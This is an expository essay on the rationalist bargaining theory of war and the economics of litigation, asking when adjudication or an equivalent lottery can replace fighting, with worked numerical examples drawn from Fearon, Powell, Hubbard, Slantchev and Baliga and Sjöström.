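# Adjudication as a cheaper substitute for war between rational agents

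## War and trial as two forms of one bargaining problem

Adjudication is the settlement of a dispute by a third party, usually a court or an arbitrator. Political scientists model war as a costly lottery, in which each side has a known chance of winning the disputed prize and both suffer losses from fighting. A trial is similar in that each litigant has some chance of winning and both pay lawyers. If the comparison holds, two states about to fight ought to prefer any procedure that gives them the same odds with smaller losses, such as a judge's ruling or even a coin toss. Yet states do fight, and those that go to court do not always obey the verdict. The same puzzle arises for any rational agents with no authority above them, including, in recent theory, AI systems.

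Hubbard (2018), in *Stalling, Conflict, and Settlement*, opens by describing the same dispute in two settings. In the first, a plaintiff has a legal claim. If she sues and goes to trial, she will win a judgment with some probability, and both parties know the stakes, the costs and her chances. In the second, an aggressor state claims territory that another state holds, and it can invade rather than sue. The rest is the same. Both pairs can see that fighting would be wasteful, so the conventional prediction is that they will settle, yet trials and wars still happen. Hubbard, a law professor, finds it odd that two separate literatures study what he calls a single "puzzle of conflict". Fearon (1995) had already noted some of the overlap in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the article on which most later bargaining theory of war builds. A footnote there remarks that part of its analysis "runs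 exactly parallel" to economists' work on pretrial bargaining.

Third parties can have very different powers in such a dispute. An arbitrator makes a decision that the disputants have agreed to treat as binding, and formal models usually also let the arbitrator enforce it. A mediator can hear the sides in private and recommend terms but cannot enforce anything. A domestic court has the backing of a sovereign, an authority that can compel every party to obey. Most of what follows examines what adjudication can still do without a sovereign.

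### The range of possible settlements

The lawsuit is the easier case to compute. Daughety and Reinganum (2012), in *Settlement*, a survey of the economics of pretrial bargaining, give the example of an inventor suing a company that used her tool without paying. Damages are 100, both sides put the chance of liability at one half, and each would spend 10 on going to court. The inventor expects to gain 50 at trial and spend 10, so she will accept any settlement of at least 40. The company expects to lose 50 and spend 10, so it will pay up to 60. The bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, therefore runs from 40 to 60. It is 20 wide because settling saves them a combined 20 in costs. More generally, if the prize is worth 1, the plaintiff wins with probability q, and each side's costs are k, the range runs from q − k to q + k.

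Fearon derives the range for a war in the same way. State A wins with probability p, and the winner picks the outcome it likes best. Fighting is therefore worth p − cA to state A, where cA is its cost of war, and 1 − p − cB to state B. State B will accept any division that leaves A no more than p + cB, so the range runs from p − cA to p + cB. In Fearon's example, two players must divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

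Where in the range the parties settle depends on who controls the offers. If the inventor can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, she gets 60; if the company makes the offer, she gets 40. In Fearon's model, state A pushes exactly as far as p + cB when it knows B's costs and can present B with a fait accompli.

Hubbard carries the comparison through the stages of each conflict. His pairs, with the odds, costs and ranges added (each side's cost of war is c where the two are equal), are these:

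| | Lawsuit | War |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Money or property | Territory |
| Claimant's chance of winning | q | p |
| Each side's cost of fighting to the end | k | c |
| Bargaining range | q − k to q + k | p − c to p + c |
| Price of starting | Filing fee | Mobilization |
| Bargain during the fight | Settlement after filing | Negotiated peace |
| Giving in | Default judgment | Capitulation |
| Breakdown of bargaining | Trial | Military victory |
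| What the winner gets | A judgment | The ceded territory |

A plaintiff whose costs exceed her expected award cannot credibly threaten to sue, and the same is true of a state whose costs of war exceed its expected gains. Fearon also needs three assumptions to show that a bargaining range exists: there is some true probability of victory, neither side is risk-seeking, and the prize can be divided, either directly or through side payments. He considers all three undemanding, so it remains to be explained why bargaining ever fails.

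### Optimism, secrets and broken promises

The early economic literature on trials explained them by divergent expectations, meaning that both sides think they will win. The historian Geoffrey Blainey explained war the same way. Suppose each side in Fearon's $100 example is certain of victory. Each then values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. No bargaining range exists when the claimant's estimate of her own chance of winning exceeds her opponent's estimate of it by more than their combined costs as a share of the stakes. The gap must exceed 40 percentage points in Fearon's example and 20 in the inventor's suit. So the cheaper the fight, whether in court or in war, the smaller the disagreement needed to start it.

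Divergent expectations explain much less about trials and wars between ideally rational agents than about actual ones. Two litigants who are each sure of winning cannot both be right, and once each learns what the other believes, at least one ought to reconsider. Daughety and Reinganum illustrate this with an election in which one person gives the Republican a 5/8 chance, another gives the Democrat a 3/4 chance, and neither changes their estimate on hearing the other's. A third person can then offer each of them a bet that looks attractive and collect $2.98 whoever wins. Fearon similarly argues that rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, and that if they differ because war is hard to predict, that is a limit on their reasoning. Divergent expectations may still explain many actual trials and wars, because real people do cling to their optimism (Daughety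 and Reinganum cite laboratory evidence of self-serving bias).

Rational agents can have private information, which is something one side knows about its strength, costs or case that the other does not. Fearon argues that private information alone does not explain war, because the sides could simply tell each other what they know. But they also have reasons to lie. Suppose a war with even odds would cost A 0.1 of the prize, and A cannot tell whether it would cost B 0.1 or 0.4, each being equally likely. A can demand 0.6 of the prize, which B will accept in either case, or 0.9, which B will accept only if its costs are high. The larger demand is worth 0.65 to A on average, so A makes it and runs a one-in-two risk of war. A low-cost B would like to announce that its costs are low, but a high-cost B would announce the same thing, so A learns nothing from it.

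The numbers only illustrate Fearon's result, but he also gives a historical case. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and had reformed its army more thoroughly than the Russians realized. It could not convince them of this just by saying so, and explaining how it meant to win might have ruined the plan. Models of litigation are now also based on private information. In some, the informed party signals the strength of its case through its offer. In others, the uninformed party makes an offer that opponents with weak cases accept and those with strong cases refuse.

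Fearon reluctantly accepts that some prizes cannot be divided, such as the Spanish throne, the dispute over which set off the Franco-Prussian War. Daughety and Reinganum mention a legal counterpart from the economist Steven Shavell, custody of a child where the law permits only sole custody. Fearon argues that the parties to such disputes could pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did over construction contracts. Robert Powell later developed the drawing of lots into a separate argument.

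Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. He describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can credibly promise not to, because there is no sheriff to enforce the promise. Between states, the danger is greatest when striking first gives an advantage. No peaceful division is stable if attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises A's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war.

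A shift in power over time can also prevent a peaceful settlement. Suppose the prize yields 1 a year forever, both sides value each year's yield a tenth less than the previous year's, and A's chance of winning a war will rise next year from 0.3 to 0.7. Fighting would reduce B's payoff by 2. If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 of a stream worth 10, minus 2, which is 5. If it waits, A can give it at most this year's entire yield of 1. From next year A will be strong enough to leave B only 0.1 a year, so B's total is at most 1.9. Both sides know all the facts and would do better under a permanent peaceful split, but B attacks because nobody can hold A to a promise of one.

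### Going to court when nothing is hidden

Courts can hold litigants to a settlement because it is a contract, but the commitment problem returns if a private settlement leaves the question of title open. *Why Go to Court?* (McBride, Skaperdas and Tsai 2014) models this case with two parties who dispute an asset that yields a return every period. In each period, a party must pay a litigation fee L to maintain its claim. If both have paid, they can divide that period's return, or either can force a trial, which costs each party a further C and permanently awards the asset to one of them.

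Settling saves C today but means paying fees of L again in every later period. Those future fees have a present value of δL/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight each party puts on the next period relative to this one. Settlement holds only if C is at least that large. With L at 30, C at 20 and δ at 0.75, the future fees come to 90, so the parties go to trial. With δ at 0, the future fees carry no weight and the parties settle. Neither party in this model is misinformed or making a mistake. When they go to trial, doing so is efficient because the ruling ends the dispute.

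McBride and colleagues then tested the prediction on 144 university students, who contested either 100 points or, to represent a longer horizon, a package standing for four rounds of 100. Where one side had a 90 percent chance of winning in court, theory predicted no trials. Trials were rare, but they rose from 11 to 20 percent of disputes with the longer horizon. At 75 percent, the longer horizon produced more trials, as predicted, but 58 percent of the weaker parties never prepared a case. At even odds, the horizon initially made no difference, but behavior moved closer to the theory in a further session that displayed the expected payoffs on screen. These results support the theory modestly, and they partly reflect whether students could calculate the payoffs.

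The same logic applies to both trial and war. *Costly Enforcement of Property Rights and the Coase Theorem* (Robson and Skaperdas, 2002) had already argued that a court decision can leave both parties better off than settling, even with no hidden information. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) finds that when long-term contracts are impossible, caring more about the future makes violent conflict more likely, because it raises the value of being rid of the opponent. Concern for the future is usually considered a reason to cooperate.

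Hubbard's explanation doesn't require a recurring dispute, only a defendant who gains by waiting. He uses debt collection to show that the usual explanation is incomplete. Of the suits the US government brings to recover defaulted student loans and overpaid benefits, 48 percent end in a default judgment, compared with 3 percent of other federal cases. In Taiwan, the rate for loan and debt cases is about 41 percent. These defendants contest neither the debt nor the amount, so disagreement over either doesn't explain why the plaintiffs had to sue.

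Suppose both sides know that a filed claim would settle at once for 50 and that filing costs the plaintiff 5. She would net 45 by suing today, so both sides would prefer any payment between 45 and 50 to a lawsuit. She asks for 47. The defendant can respond with a counteroffer, which takes a turn. If money loses 1 percent of its value each turn, he needs to offer only 44.55, which is what suing on her next turn would then be worth to her. At the start, that offer is worth about 44.1 to her, less than the 45 from suing today, so she files immediately. The trial date is then fixed, so the defendant gains nothing more by stalling, and they settle for the 50 they both foresaw, after she has spent 5 on filing. The same reasoning applies to a state that holds disputed land and is willing to prolong negotiations.

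The result is sensitive to the model's assumptions, as Hubbard partly concedes. If the defendant makes the first offer, he offers 44.55, the plaintiff accepts and nobody files. The parties may also settle early if stalling loses the defendant money or damages his reputation. The result also weakens as offers come faster, because the plaintiff's advantage from suing at once shrinks toward zero while the defendant still stands to lose the whole 5, so a small concession from him would prevent the suit. The model is most convincing for one-off disputes with someone who does not intend to pay until forced to. Interest on the award helps, but Hubbard shows that even perfect interest may not remove the problem, because part of a filed claim's value comes from the defendant's legal costs, which interest does not preserve.

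### Where the likeness stops

In all these models of litigation, the transfer a judge orders happens because the state enforces it. The losing company still has the money when the court rules, and it pays because officials will otherwise take it. By the time a war is won, the victor's troops are usually on the disputed land and the loser is too weak to remove them. Fearon builds this difference into his payoffs for war by letting the winner choose its favorite outcome. A judge who awards the same land to a claimant does not put the claimant's troops on it. Without a sovereign to enforce the ruling, the holder can ignore it and stay, and the claimant must still choose between fighting and putting up with it. Among states, a verdict alone therefore does not provide the permanent title on which *Why Go to Court?* depends.

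The other difference is how the parties come to be in court. A plaintiff can sue without the defendant's consent, and a defendant who stays away loses by default. A state can likewise invade without its opponent's consent. Trial and war therefore share a row in the table, because one party can impose either on the other when talks fail, and the expected result sets the terms of any settlement. Between states, a court normally has jurisdiction only if both have consented to it, so adjudication belongs with the settlements. It is a deal that two armed parties may or may not strike, and each will agree to it only if it expects to do at least as well before the judge as on the battlefield. Secrets, bluffing and the fear of later betrayal can prevent that deal as easily as they prevent a partition of the land.

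## Why a lottery with the same odds beats fighting

Suppose two states dispute a shrine they cannot divide, and each would rather fight than leave it to the other. Fearon allowed that such a dispute could in principle lead rational states to war, because neither possible outcome falls within their bargaining range. Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that even here, both sides would prefer some peaceful deal to war. War would give each side some chance of winning the shrine but do a lot of damage. Drawing lots with the same odds would give each side the same chance without the damage.

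In Powell's model, A wins the whole territory with probability p, B wins it with probability 1 − p, and fighting destroys a fraction d of its value. War is therefore worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. If they agree to draw lots instead, with A winning with probability p, these values rise to p and 1 − p. With p at 0.6 and a fifth of the value destroyed, war is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B, while the draw is worth 0.6 and 0.4. Both sides gain however lopsided the odds are, as long as fighting destroys something. The draw is an equivalent lottery, a procedure that gives each side the same chance of winning as war without the destruction.

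The argument also covers wars with several stages, such as threats, mobilization, multiple campaigns and a failed truce. If both sides are rational and have the same information, they can still work out the overall chance that the war ends in A's favor, and the average losses along the way. A lottery with that overall chance leaves both better off. Powell needs the shared information so that both sides calculate the same odds. If they disagree about the odds, they may disagree about which lottery is equivalent to their war.

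A lottery can satisfy even sides that like risk, while a division of the prize may not. Fearon, who left such sides out of his model, compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many, with Hitler a possible exception. Suppose two such leaders have even odds in a war, and each values a share of the prize at its square, so half the prize is worth 0.25 and all of it is worth 1. If fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, war is worth 0.4 to each. Each would need about 63 percent of the prize to do as well without fighting, so no division can satisfy both. A coin toss for the whole prize is worth 0.5 to each. It offers the same odds as war without the losses from fighting, so both prefer it however much they like risk, unless they also enjoy the fighting. Powell credits Fearon with pointing this out to him.

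Powell extends the reasoning to surprise attacks. Suppose two evenly matched sides each have an 80 percent chance of winning if they strike first, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.15. If both rush to attack and are equally likely to strike first, the war is worth 0.35 to each, so both would do better with a coin toss, which is worth 0.5. But a surprise attack just before the toss is worth 0.65, so each side would break an agreement to hold the toss, even though both prefer it to a war in which both rush to attack.

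Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration of a contract dispute. Litigation is expensive, so both parties will prefer arbitration if it gives them roughly the same chances of winning as a trial would. In the inventor's lawsuit, with damages of 100 and even odds, the chances don't have to match exactly. If arbitration costs each side 2 and a trial costs each side 10, she will accept any arbitrator who gives her at least a 42 percent chance of winning, and the company will accept any who gives her at most 58 percent. Powell adds that the arbitration must be "truly binding", because it has little benefit if the loser can still go to court or refuse to comply.

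A commercial arbitrator's award is binding because courts will normally enforce it, but states that draw lots for a shrine have no court to enforce the result. Powell concludes that the obstacle to a deal is a commitment problem, not the shrine's indivisibility.

Powell acknowledges that this builds on Fearon's brief remarks about drawing lots and taking turns. Fearon imagined the rival candidates for the Spanish throne alternating, perhaps three years for the Hapsburg and one for the Hohenzollern. He thought this would have violated too many conventions to work at home. Powell goes further and drops indivisibility from the list of explanations for war, which leaves private information and commitment problems.

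### When the sides can simply split the prize

Most prizes do not require a lottery. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) show that if the prize is divisible and neither side likes risk, both do better by taking shares equal to their chances of winning than by fighting. A side with a 60 percent chance of winning a war over land would take 60 percent of the land. A side that dislikes risk will prefer this to a 60 percent chance of getting all of it. If it values a share at its square root, the 60 percent share is worth about 0.77 to it and the lottery is worth 0.6.

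Money can make up the difference when land is hard to divide. Fearon mentions the American purchases of Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. In 1898 President McKinley also looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, though the war came anyway. Baliga and Sjöström cite Carthage, which avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents. In another survey, *The Reasons for Wars* (2009), Jackson and Morelli conclude that states can transfer wealth in so many ways that indivisibility will rarely cause a war.

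Other scholars think indivisible prizes matter more. Powell cites Ron Hassner, who argues that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and Monica Toft, who attributes ethnic violence to the indivisibility of territory. He also cites Stacie Goddard, who argues that territory comes to seem indivisible because of how the parties justify their claims to it. Powell answers that a lottery is still available, whatever made the prize indivisible.

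That answer is less convincing for a holy city than for a border post. Baliga and Sjöström point out that pride and ideology can also rule out settling a dispute with a coin. A government that staked a holy city on a coin toss might lose power for it, even if it won the toss. If the lottery would do as much harm as a war, it has no advantage. A court might do better than a coin here, since a government may find it easier to tell its public that it lost a legal argument than a bet.

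### Who will agree to adjudication

Any real court or arbitrator costs something and is unlikely to reproduce the odds of war exactly. Let q be A's chance of winning the adjudication and k the cost of it to each side. If the loser obeys, adjudication is worth q − k to A and 1 − q − k to B. With c again as each side's cost of war, A will agree to adjudication if q − k is at least p − c, and B will agree if 1 − q − k is at least 1 − p − c. Both conditions hold when

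p − (c − k) ≤ q ≤ p + (c − k).

The adjudicator's odds can therefore differ from war's in either direction by up to c − k, the amount each side saves by not fighting.

This example applies the model to invented numbers. Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war that would cost each side 0.15, while adjudication would cost each side 0.02. War is worth 0.45 to A and 0.25 to B. A lottery with the same odds is worth 0.58 to A and 0.38 to B, so each gains 0.13. Both will accept any lottery in which A's chance of winning, q, is from 0.47 to 0.73. At 0.47, A does no better than in war, and B gains the whole combined saving of 0.26. At 0.73, the outcomes are reversed.

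A fair coin falls within this range, so the two sides could use one. But if A's chance of winning the war were 0.8, war would be worth 0.65 to A and a fair coin only 0.48. A would refuse the coin, though B would much prefer it to war. With these costs, a fair coin is acceptable to both sides only if A's chance of winning the war is between 0.37 and 0.63. The limits are narrower when war costs less. If war cost each side only 0.05, the adjudicator's odds could differ from the odds in war by no more than 0.03.

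This is a serious restriction on courts. A judge who decides a case on its legal merits has no reason to give the stronger army better odds, so a strong state with a weak case will stay away. Gent and Shannon (2014) reach a similar conclusion by modeling arbitration and adjudication as part of bargaining under the threat of war. In their model, states turn to a court or arbitrator only when they expect the ruling to reflect the balance of power between them.

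A lottery with the same odds as a war may not satisfy both sides if the war would be long. *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd, 2020) studies conflicts in which a side keeps some of the prize while the fighting lasts. The Tamil Tigers, for instance, ran their own state for more than two decades before losing the Sri Lankan civil war. Suppose B holds all the disputed land and would keep it until the war ended, when A would have a 60 percent chance of taking it. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.15 a year, on a scale where holding all the land for a year is worth 1. B is impatient and gives the war years half the total weight, while A gives them only a tenth.

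On these invented figures, war is worth 0.625 to B, mainly because B keeps the land in the meantime. An immediate lottery with the same odds is worth only 0.4 to B, so B refuses it. Both sides would gain from a lottery whose result took effect only when the war would have ended. It is worth 0.7 to B and 0.54 to A, compared with 0.525 to A for war. But if B lost the lottery, it would rather fight when the date arrived than hand over the land. Spaniel and colleagues find the same problem with a postponed division of the land. They compare such a division to a weighted coin flip for an indivisible prize, which would also avoid war if anyone could trust the loser to honor the result.

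### Who will obey the result

Once the adjudicator has ruled, both sides have already paid k, and q no longer matters. The loser compares its share under the ruling with what it could get by fighting. Suppose the ruling leaves it nothing and does not change its chance of winning a war. Rejecting the ruling may bring a defiance cost s, such as a damaged reputation, on top of the cost of war. In the example with p at 0.6, A will accept a total loss only if s is at least 0.45, which is what war is worth to A. B will accept one only if s is at least 0.25. The stronger side therefore needs a larger deterrent.

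If s is zero, whichever side loses will fight, so adjudication only postpones the war. Adjudication is then worth 0.43 to A and 0.23 to B, which is the value of war minus the 0.02 that each has spent on the adjudicator. Both can foresee this, so neither agrees to adjudication. Jackson and Morelli likewise attribute the absence of such lotteries to the parties' inability to commit to the result.

Both sides must also be willing to obey a ruling against them. Suppose s is 0.3, so that B would accept a total loss but A would not. If A wins in court, it gets the prize. If B wins, A fights anyway, and B gets only the 0.25 that war was already worth to it. With q at 0.6, adjudication is worth just 0.08 to B. Changing the odds cannot solve this, because even if B were certain to win in court, it would still have to fight and would be 0.02 worse off than if it had gone straight to war. B will agree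 only if s is at least 0.45, which is enough to make A obey.

| With p = q = 0.6, c = 0.15 and k = 0.02 | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Lottery, either loser obeys (s at least 0.45) | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Lottery, only B would obey a loss (s = 0.3) | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Lottery, neither would obey a loss (s = 0) | 0.43 | 0.23 |

A judge who can divide the prize has an easier task. Let x be the share awarded to A. With no defiance cost, A will obey if x is at least 0.45, and B will obey if x is at most 0.75, which leaves B at least 0.25. These limits are the ends of the bargaining range, p − c and p + c. A defiance cost of s extends the range by s at each end, so if s is 0.1, both sides will obey any award between 0.35 and 0.85. The award can still be uncertain beforehand. If the judge is equally likely to award A 0.5 or 0.7, A expects 0.6 on average, and neither side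 will want to fight over either award. Gent and Shannon's conclusion about going to court applies here too, since the states in their model comply with a ruling only under the same condition. But a state decides whether to go to court based on the average ruling it expects, and then decides whether to obey once it knows the actual ruling.

The comparison with a divisible prize also weakens Powell's claim that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. If striking first brings no advantage, two sides can keep the peace without binding promises by dividing the prize in proportion to their strength. Baliga and Sjöström call this division self-enforcing because each side prefers its share to war. When the prize is indivisible, the judge can only award A everything or nothing, and both awards are outside the range from 0.45 to 0.75. Powell is right that a binding promise would solve the problem,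 but so would a divisible prize. In this example, war therefore requires both indivisibility and the inability to commit.

Even a division within the range can fail if it changes the balance of power. Suppose the judge awards A 70 percent of the land, including a mountain ridge that raises A's chance of winning a new war from 0.6 to 0.9. War is now worth 0.75 to A, which is more than the 0.7 it holds, so A attacks even though its award already exceeded its original chance of winning. Baliga and Sjöström call this danger Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. Jackson and Morelli note that a transfer can sometimes make war less likely, because a state that gives up resources may become a less attractive target or a less threatening neighbor.

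Even a side that loses everything will obey without any defiance cost when war costs each side more than its chance of winning is worth, so that c is greater than both p and 1 − p. If A's chance is still 0.6 but war costs each side 0.7, war is worth −0.1 to A and −0.3 to B, so both would rather have nothing than fight. Baliga and Sjöström exclude this possibility in their bargaining model by assuming that each player "would rather fight than get nothing". Jackson and Morelli make the related point that rational states will normally go to war only if at least one of them expects to gain by it.

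The exception depends on what war destroys. In Powell's version, fighting destroys only part of the prize, so a side that has lost the lottery has nothing more to lose. If it has some chance of winning, war is still worth something to it, because p(1 − d) is greater than zero. The loser will obey the result only if war also threatens things it would otherwise keep, such as its soldiers' lives or its own cities.

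But if war is that destructive, neither side can credibly threaten to start one, and a state that already holds the prize has no reason to risk it in court. The exception matters more when nobody yet holds the prize, as with a vacant throne, or when the sides might go to war without meaning to. Baliga and Sjöström describe how Britain and France sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio valley in the 1750s to stake their claims. Local commanders clashed, neither government found a way to back down, and the two countries went to war, though according to the history Baliga and Sjöström cite, neither had wanted to. Rivals who see that danger in time might accept a ruling that leaves one of them with nothing.

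## What a war reveals and what a judge can reveal

Two sides can agree on an equivalent lottery only if they agree on the odds of the war. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, B puts A's chance at 0.4, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A expects 0.6 of the prize from fighting and will accept no less. B expects 0.5, so it will concede at most 0.5, and no split of the prize satisfies both.

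A court with fixed, known odds cannot satisfy both either. If going to court costs each side 0.02, A will go only if its chance of winning there is at least 0.62, and B only if that chance is at most 0.48. Both sides will accept such a court only if their estimates of A's chance of winning a war differ by at most 2(c − k), where c − k is what each side saves by going to court instead of fighting. Here that limit is 0.16, but the estimates differ by 0.3.

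Now suppose a procedure that also costs each side 0.02 always picks the side that would have won the war. A expects to win the war with probability 0.7, so the procedure is worth 0.68 to A. B expects to win with probability 0.6, so the procedure is worth 0.58 to B. Both accept, because each side gains 0.08 over war whatever it believes about its chances. The two values add up to more than the whole prize, so at least one side is too optimistic, but they can agree without finding out which.

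The procedure doesn't have to be perfect. If in 60 percent of cases it picks the side that would have won, and in the rest it tosses a fair coin, it is worth 0.60 to A and 0.54 to B, which is just enough for A. If the coin instead gives A a 55 percent chance, the procedure needs to pick the would-be winner in only about 47 percent of cases, with the coin deciding the rest. Below that, no weighting of the coin satisfies both sides.

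### Can rational opponents both be optimistic?

The example assumes the disagreement, although rational opponents should learn from each other's confidence. The political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued in 2007 that mutual optimism, the theory that wars start because both sides expect to do well, is incoherent as an account of rational war. Slantchev and Tarar reply in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation for War* (2010) that Fey and Ramsay's models allow one side to impose peace on an opponent who strictly prefers to fight. War would then be absent from those models for reasons unrelated to optimism. The objection is fair because a state can invade without its victim's consent.

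Slantchev and Tarar argue that existing models already explain how optimism leads to war, either because a side takes a calculated risk or because a strong side has to do something costly to prove its strength. To illustrate the calculated risk with the figures above, suppose A would win with probability 0.4 against a strong B and 0.8 against a weak one, and A thinks there is a three-in-four chance that B is weak. A then estimates its overall chance of winning at 0.7, while a strong B knows it is 0.4, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. If A can make only one demand, it can ask for 0.5, which either type of B will accept, or 0.9, which only a weak B will accept. The larger demand is worth 0.75 to A on average, so A makes it and ends up at war whenever B is strong.

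The optimism here isn't strictly mutual, because only B has private information and a strong B is right about the odds. Slantchev and Tarar's model has the same limitation. *Litigation with Symmetric Bargaining and Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Friedman and Wittman, 2003) comes closer to mutual optimism. Economists who study litigation had a similar argument over divergent expectations, and the paper tried to reconcile the old intuition with rational behavior. In its model, each litigant privately sees a number between 0 and 1, and the court would award the average of the two. The plaintiff submits a demand and the defendant an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the demand, they settle at the midpoint. Otherwise they go to trial.

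Both litigants allow for what the other may know, yet trials happen. When a trial costs each side 0.1, 82 percent of cases go to trial. At 0.2, 32 percent do, and at one third or more every case settles. Trials do not require optimism, however. At a cost of 0.1, the parties go to trial unless the defendant's number exceeds the plaintiff's by at least 0.4, so a defendant who has seen worse news than the plaintiff may still go to trial. Private information on both sides can therefore explain costly fights between rational opponents, though "both sides expect to win" describes some of them poorly.

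Many models of war are also weak because they allow only one offer. Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) point out that in most of them, the state receiving the offer must either accept it or fight. In the example, a strong B would reveal its strength by refusing A's demand for 0.9, and A would then gladly settle for 0.5. But if A always made a better offer after a refusal, a weak B would refuse too, so A can learn from a refusal only if refusing has some downside for B.

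### How fighting changes the estimates

Fighting can impose that cost. The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner argued in 2000 that battles reveal information that bargaining alone cannot. In a later model by Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner, an uninformed state makes offers between battles, which also use up both sides' resources. Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004) likewise treats war as a costly process during which either state may collapse.

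In Slantchev's (2003) *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, both sides take turns making offers, and after each refusal they fight a battle over one objective, such as a fort. A side that captures every objective wins the whole prize. B knows A's chance of winning each battle, but A does not. If both knew it, they would settle immediately, even though chance would still decide any battle they fought.

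Slantchev gives a numerical example with ten objectives. A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B is strong, in which case A will win 15 percent of battles. If B is only moderately strong, A will win 75 percent. If B's behavior in negotiations reveals nothing, A can learn only from the fighting. By Bayes' rule, winning a battle lowers A's estimate of the chance that B is strong to about 2 percent, and losing one raises it to 27 percent. Two straight losses would raise it to 56 percent. A never becomes certain from fighting alone, because a moderately strong B can also win several battles in a row by luck.

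A can learn more from a well-chosen demand than from a battle. Suppose A holds six of the ten objectives and demands 0.35 of the prize. A moderately strong B accepts, since refusing means fighting a battle it will probably lose. A strong B refuses, so A learns that it is strong. They fight one battle and then settle, with A getting 0.30 if it won and 0.24 if it lost. A could have avoided the risk of a battle by demanding 0.32, which either type of B would have accepted. A prefers to demand 0.35 as long as it thinks the chance that B is strong is below 30 percent.

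Slantchev concludes that battles provide noisier information than bargaining but are harder to manipulate. Under his principle of convergence, war stops being useful once the sides' expectations are close enough for them to settle. They need only agree on how likely the possible outcomes are, and neither has to believe it will lose. A state may even start a war it expects to lose, if its opponent overestimates it and will offer good terms to end the fighting early.

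Slantchev (2006) corrected a mistake in the original proof in a paper with the same title, which is the source of the figures above. He maintains that the substantive conclusions still hold, but B's own proposals look less informative in the corrected model. If B makes the first offer in the example and both sides are patient, even a moderately strong B demands the whole prize, so A learns nothing from the exchange before they fight a battle. B makes this demand because it expects 0.56 from waiting for A's next offer, compared with 0.26 from a proposal that A would accept but that would reveal B's type.

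### Wars that last longer than the uncertainty

Real wars often continue for months or years without either side making an offer that the other might accept. This is puzzling if fighting and bargaining reveal so much, because wars should then be short. Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, notes that in Powell's model, states that can make offers quickly avoid war when only its costs are uncertain, and may fight, but not for long, when the odds are uncertain.

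One answer is that the sides have little left to learn but don't trust each other. The Allies demanded Germany's unconditional surrender from January 1943, largely because they doubted that anyone could enforce a deal with Hitler. Fearon thinks this cannot be the whole explanation, because many long wars end in a negotiated settlement, apparently after the sides have learned something from the fighting.

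His own model combines both problems. A government faces rebels who are either impossible to defeat or weak enough that it may eventually destroy them. It would like to make a low offer that only weak rebels would accept. But accepting would reveal their weakness, and the government could then worsen the terms. To get weak rebels to accept despite this risk, it would have to offer so much that strong rebels would also accept, collect the benefits for a while and return to war. The government therefore makes offers it knows the rebels will refuse, and learns about their strength from whether they survive. Suppose it is initially 80 percent sure that the rebels are weak, and weak rebels have a 70 percent chance of surviving each year. If the rebels are still there after five years, the government should think there is a 60 percent chance that they are strong.

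*Long Wars* (Baliga and Sjöström 2023) shows that private information can prolong a war even when the sides can make binding agreements and unlimited offers. As an invented example, suppose that on average A would collapse after ten years of fighting and a weak B after two, while a strong B never would. A is initially 80 percent sure that B is weak. During the war each side gets 0.3 a year from a prize that would yield 1 a year in peace, and both discount the future by 5 percent a year. War is then initially worth 77 percent of the prize to a strong B and 65 percent to A. These shares total more than the whole prize, so A will not offer a strong B enough to stop fighting until it is much more convinced that B is strong. The paper's theorem implies that a strong B has at least a 49 percent chance of fighting for two years or more, however quickly A can make new offers.

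Information may therefore still matter in a long war. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a credible test of strength that used few resources could prevent years of fighting. In Fearon's model, such a test could identify weak rebels without fighting, but it would not stop a government from exploiting what it had learned.

Some wars would continue even with such a test. In *Slow to Learn*, a study of bargaining during war, one side does not know how much of its territory the other wants to conquer, and their expectations may fail to converge. A forecast of who would win does not reveal how much the other side wants. Slantchev (2003), in *The Power to Hurt*, finds that fighting can occur even when neither side has any secrets for an adjudicator to reveal. Many settlements are possible, and each side keeps fighting because it expects a worse one if it makes a serious offer early.

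### What the adjudicator would have to observe

The example with a strong or weak B also shows why asking the sides about their strength is not enough. Suppose a procedure relies only on what they say and always prevents war. It must give a strong B at least the 0.5 it expects from fighting. But a weak B can make the same claims, so it must also get at least 0.5. That leaves A with at most 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 it expects from war, so no such procedure can satisfy everyone.

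Baliga and Sjöström report a more general version of this result. When military strength is private information, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even if the sides can sign a binding treaty and striking first has no advantage. A strong side can get a larger share only by accepting some risk of war, since otherwise weak sides would imitate it. The problem disappears if the only private information is how much each side minds fighting. Both sides then agree on the odds of winning, so a neutral party can propose shares in proportion to strength without asking how much either side minds fighting.

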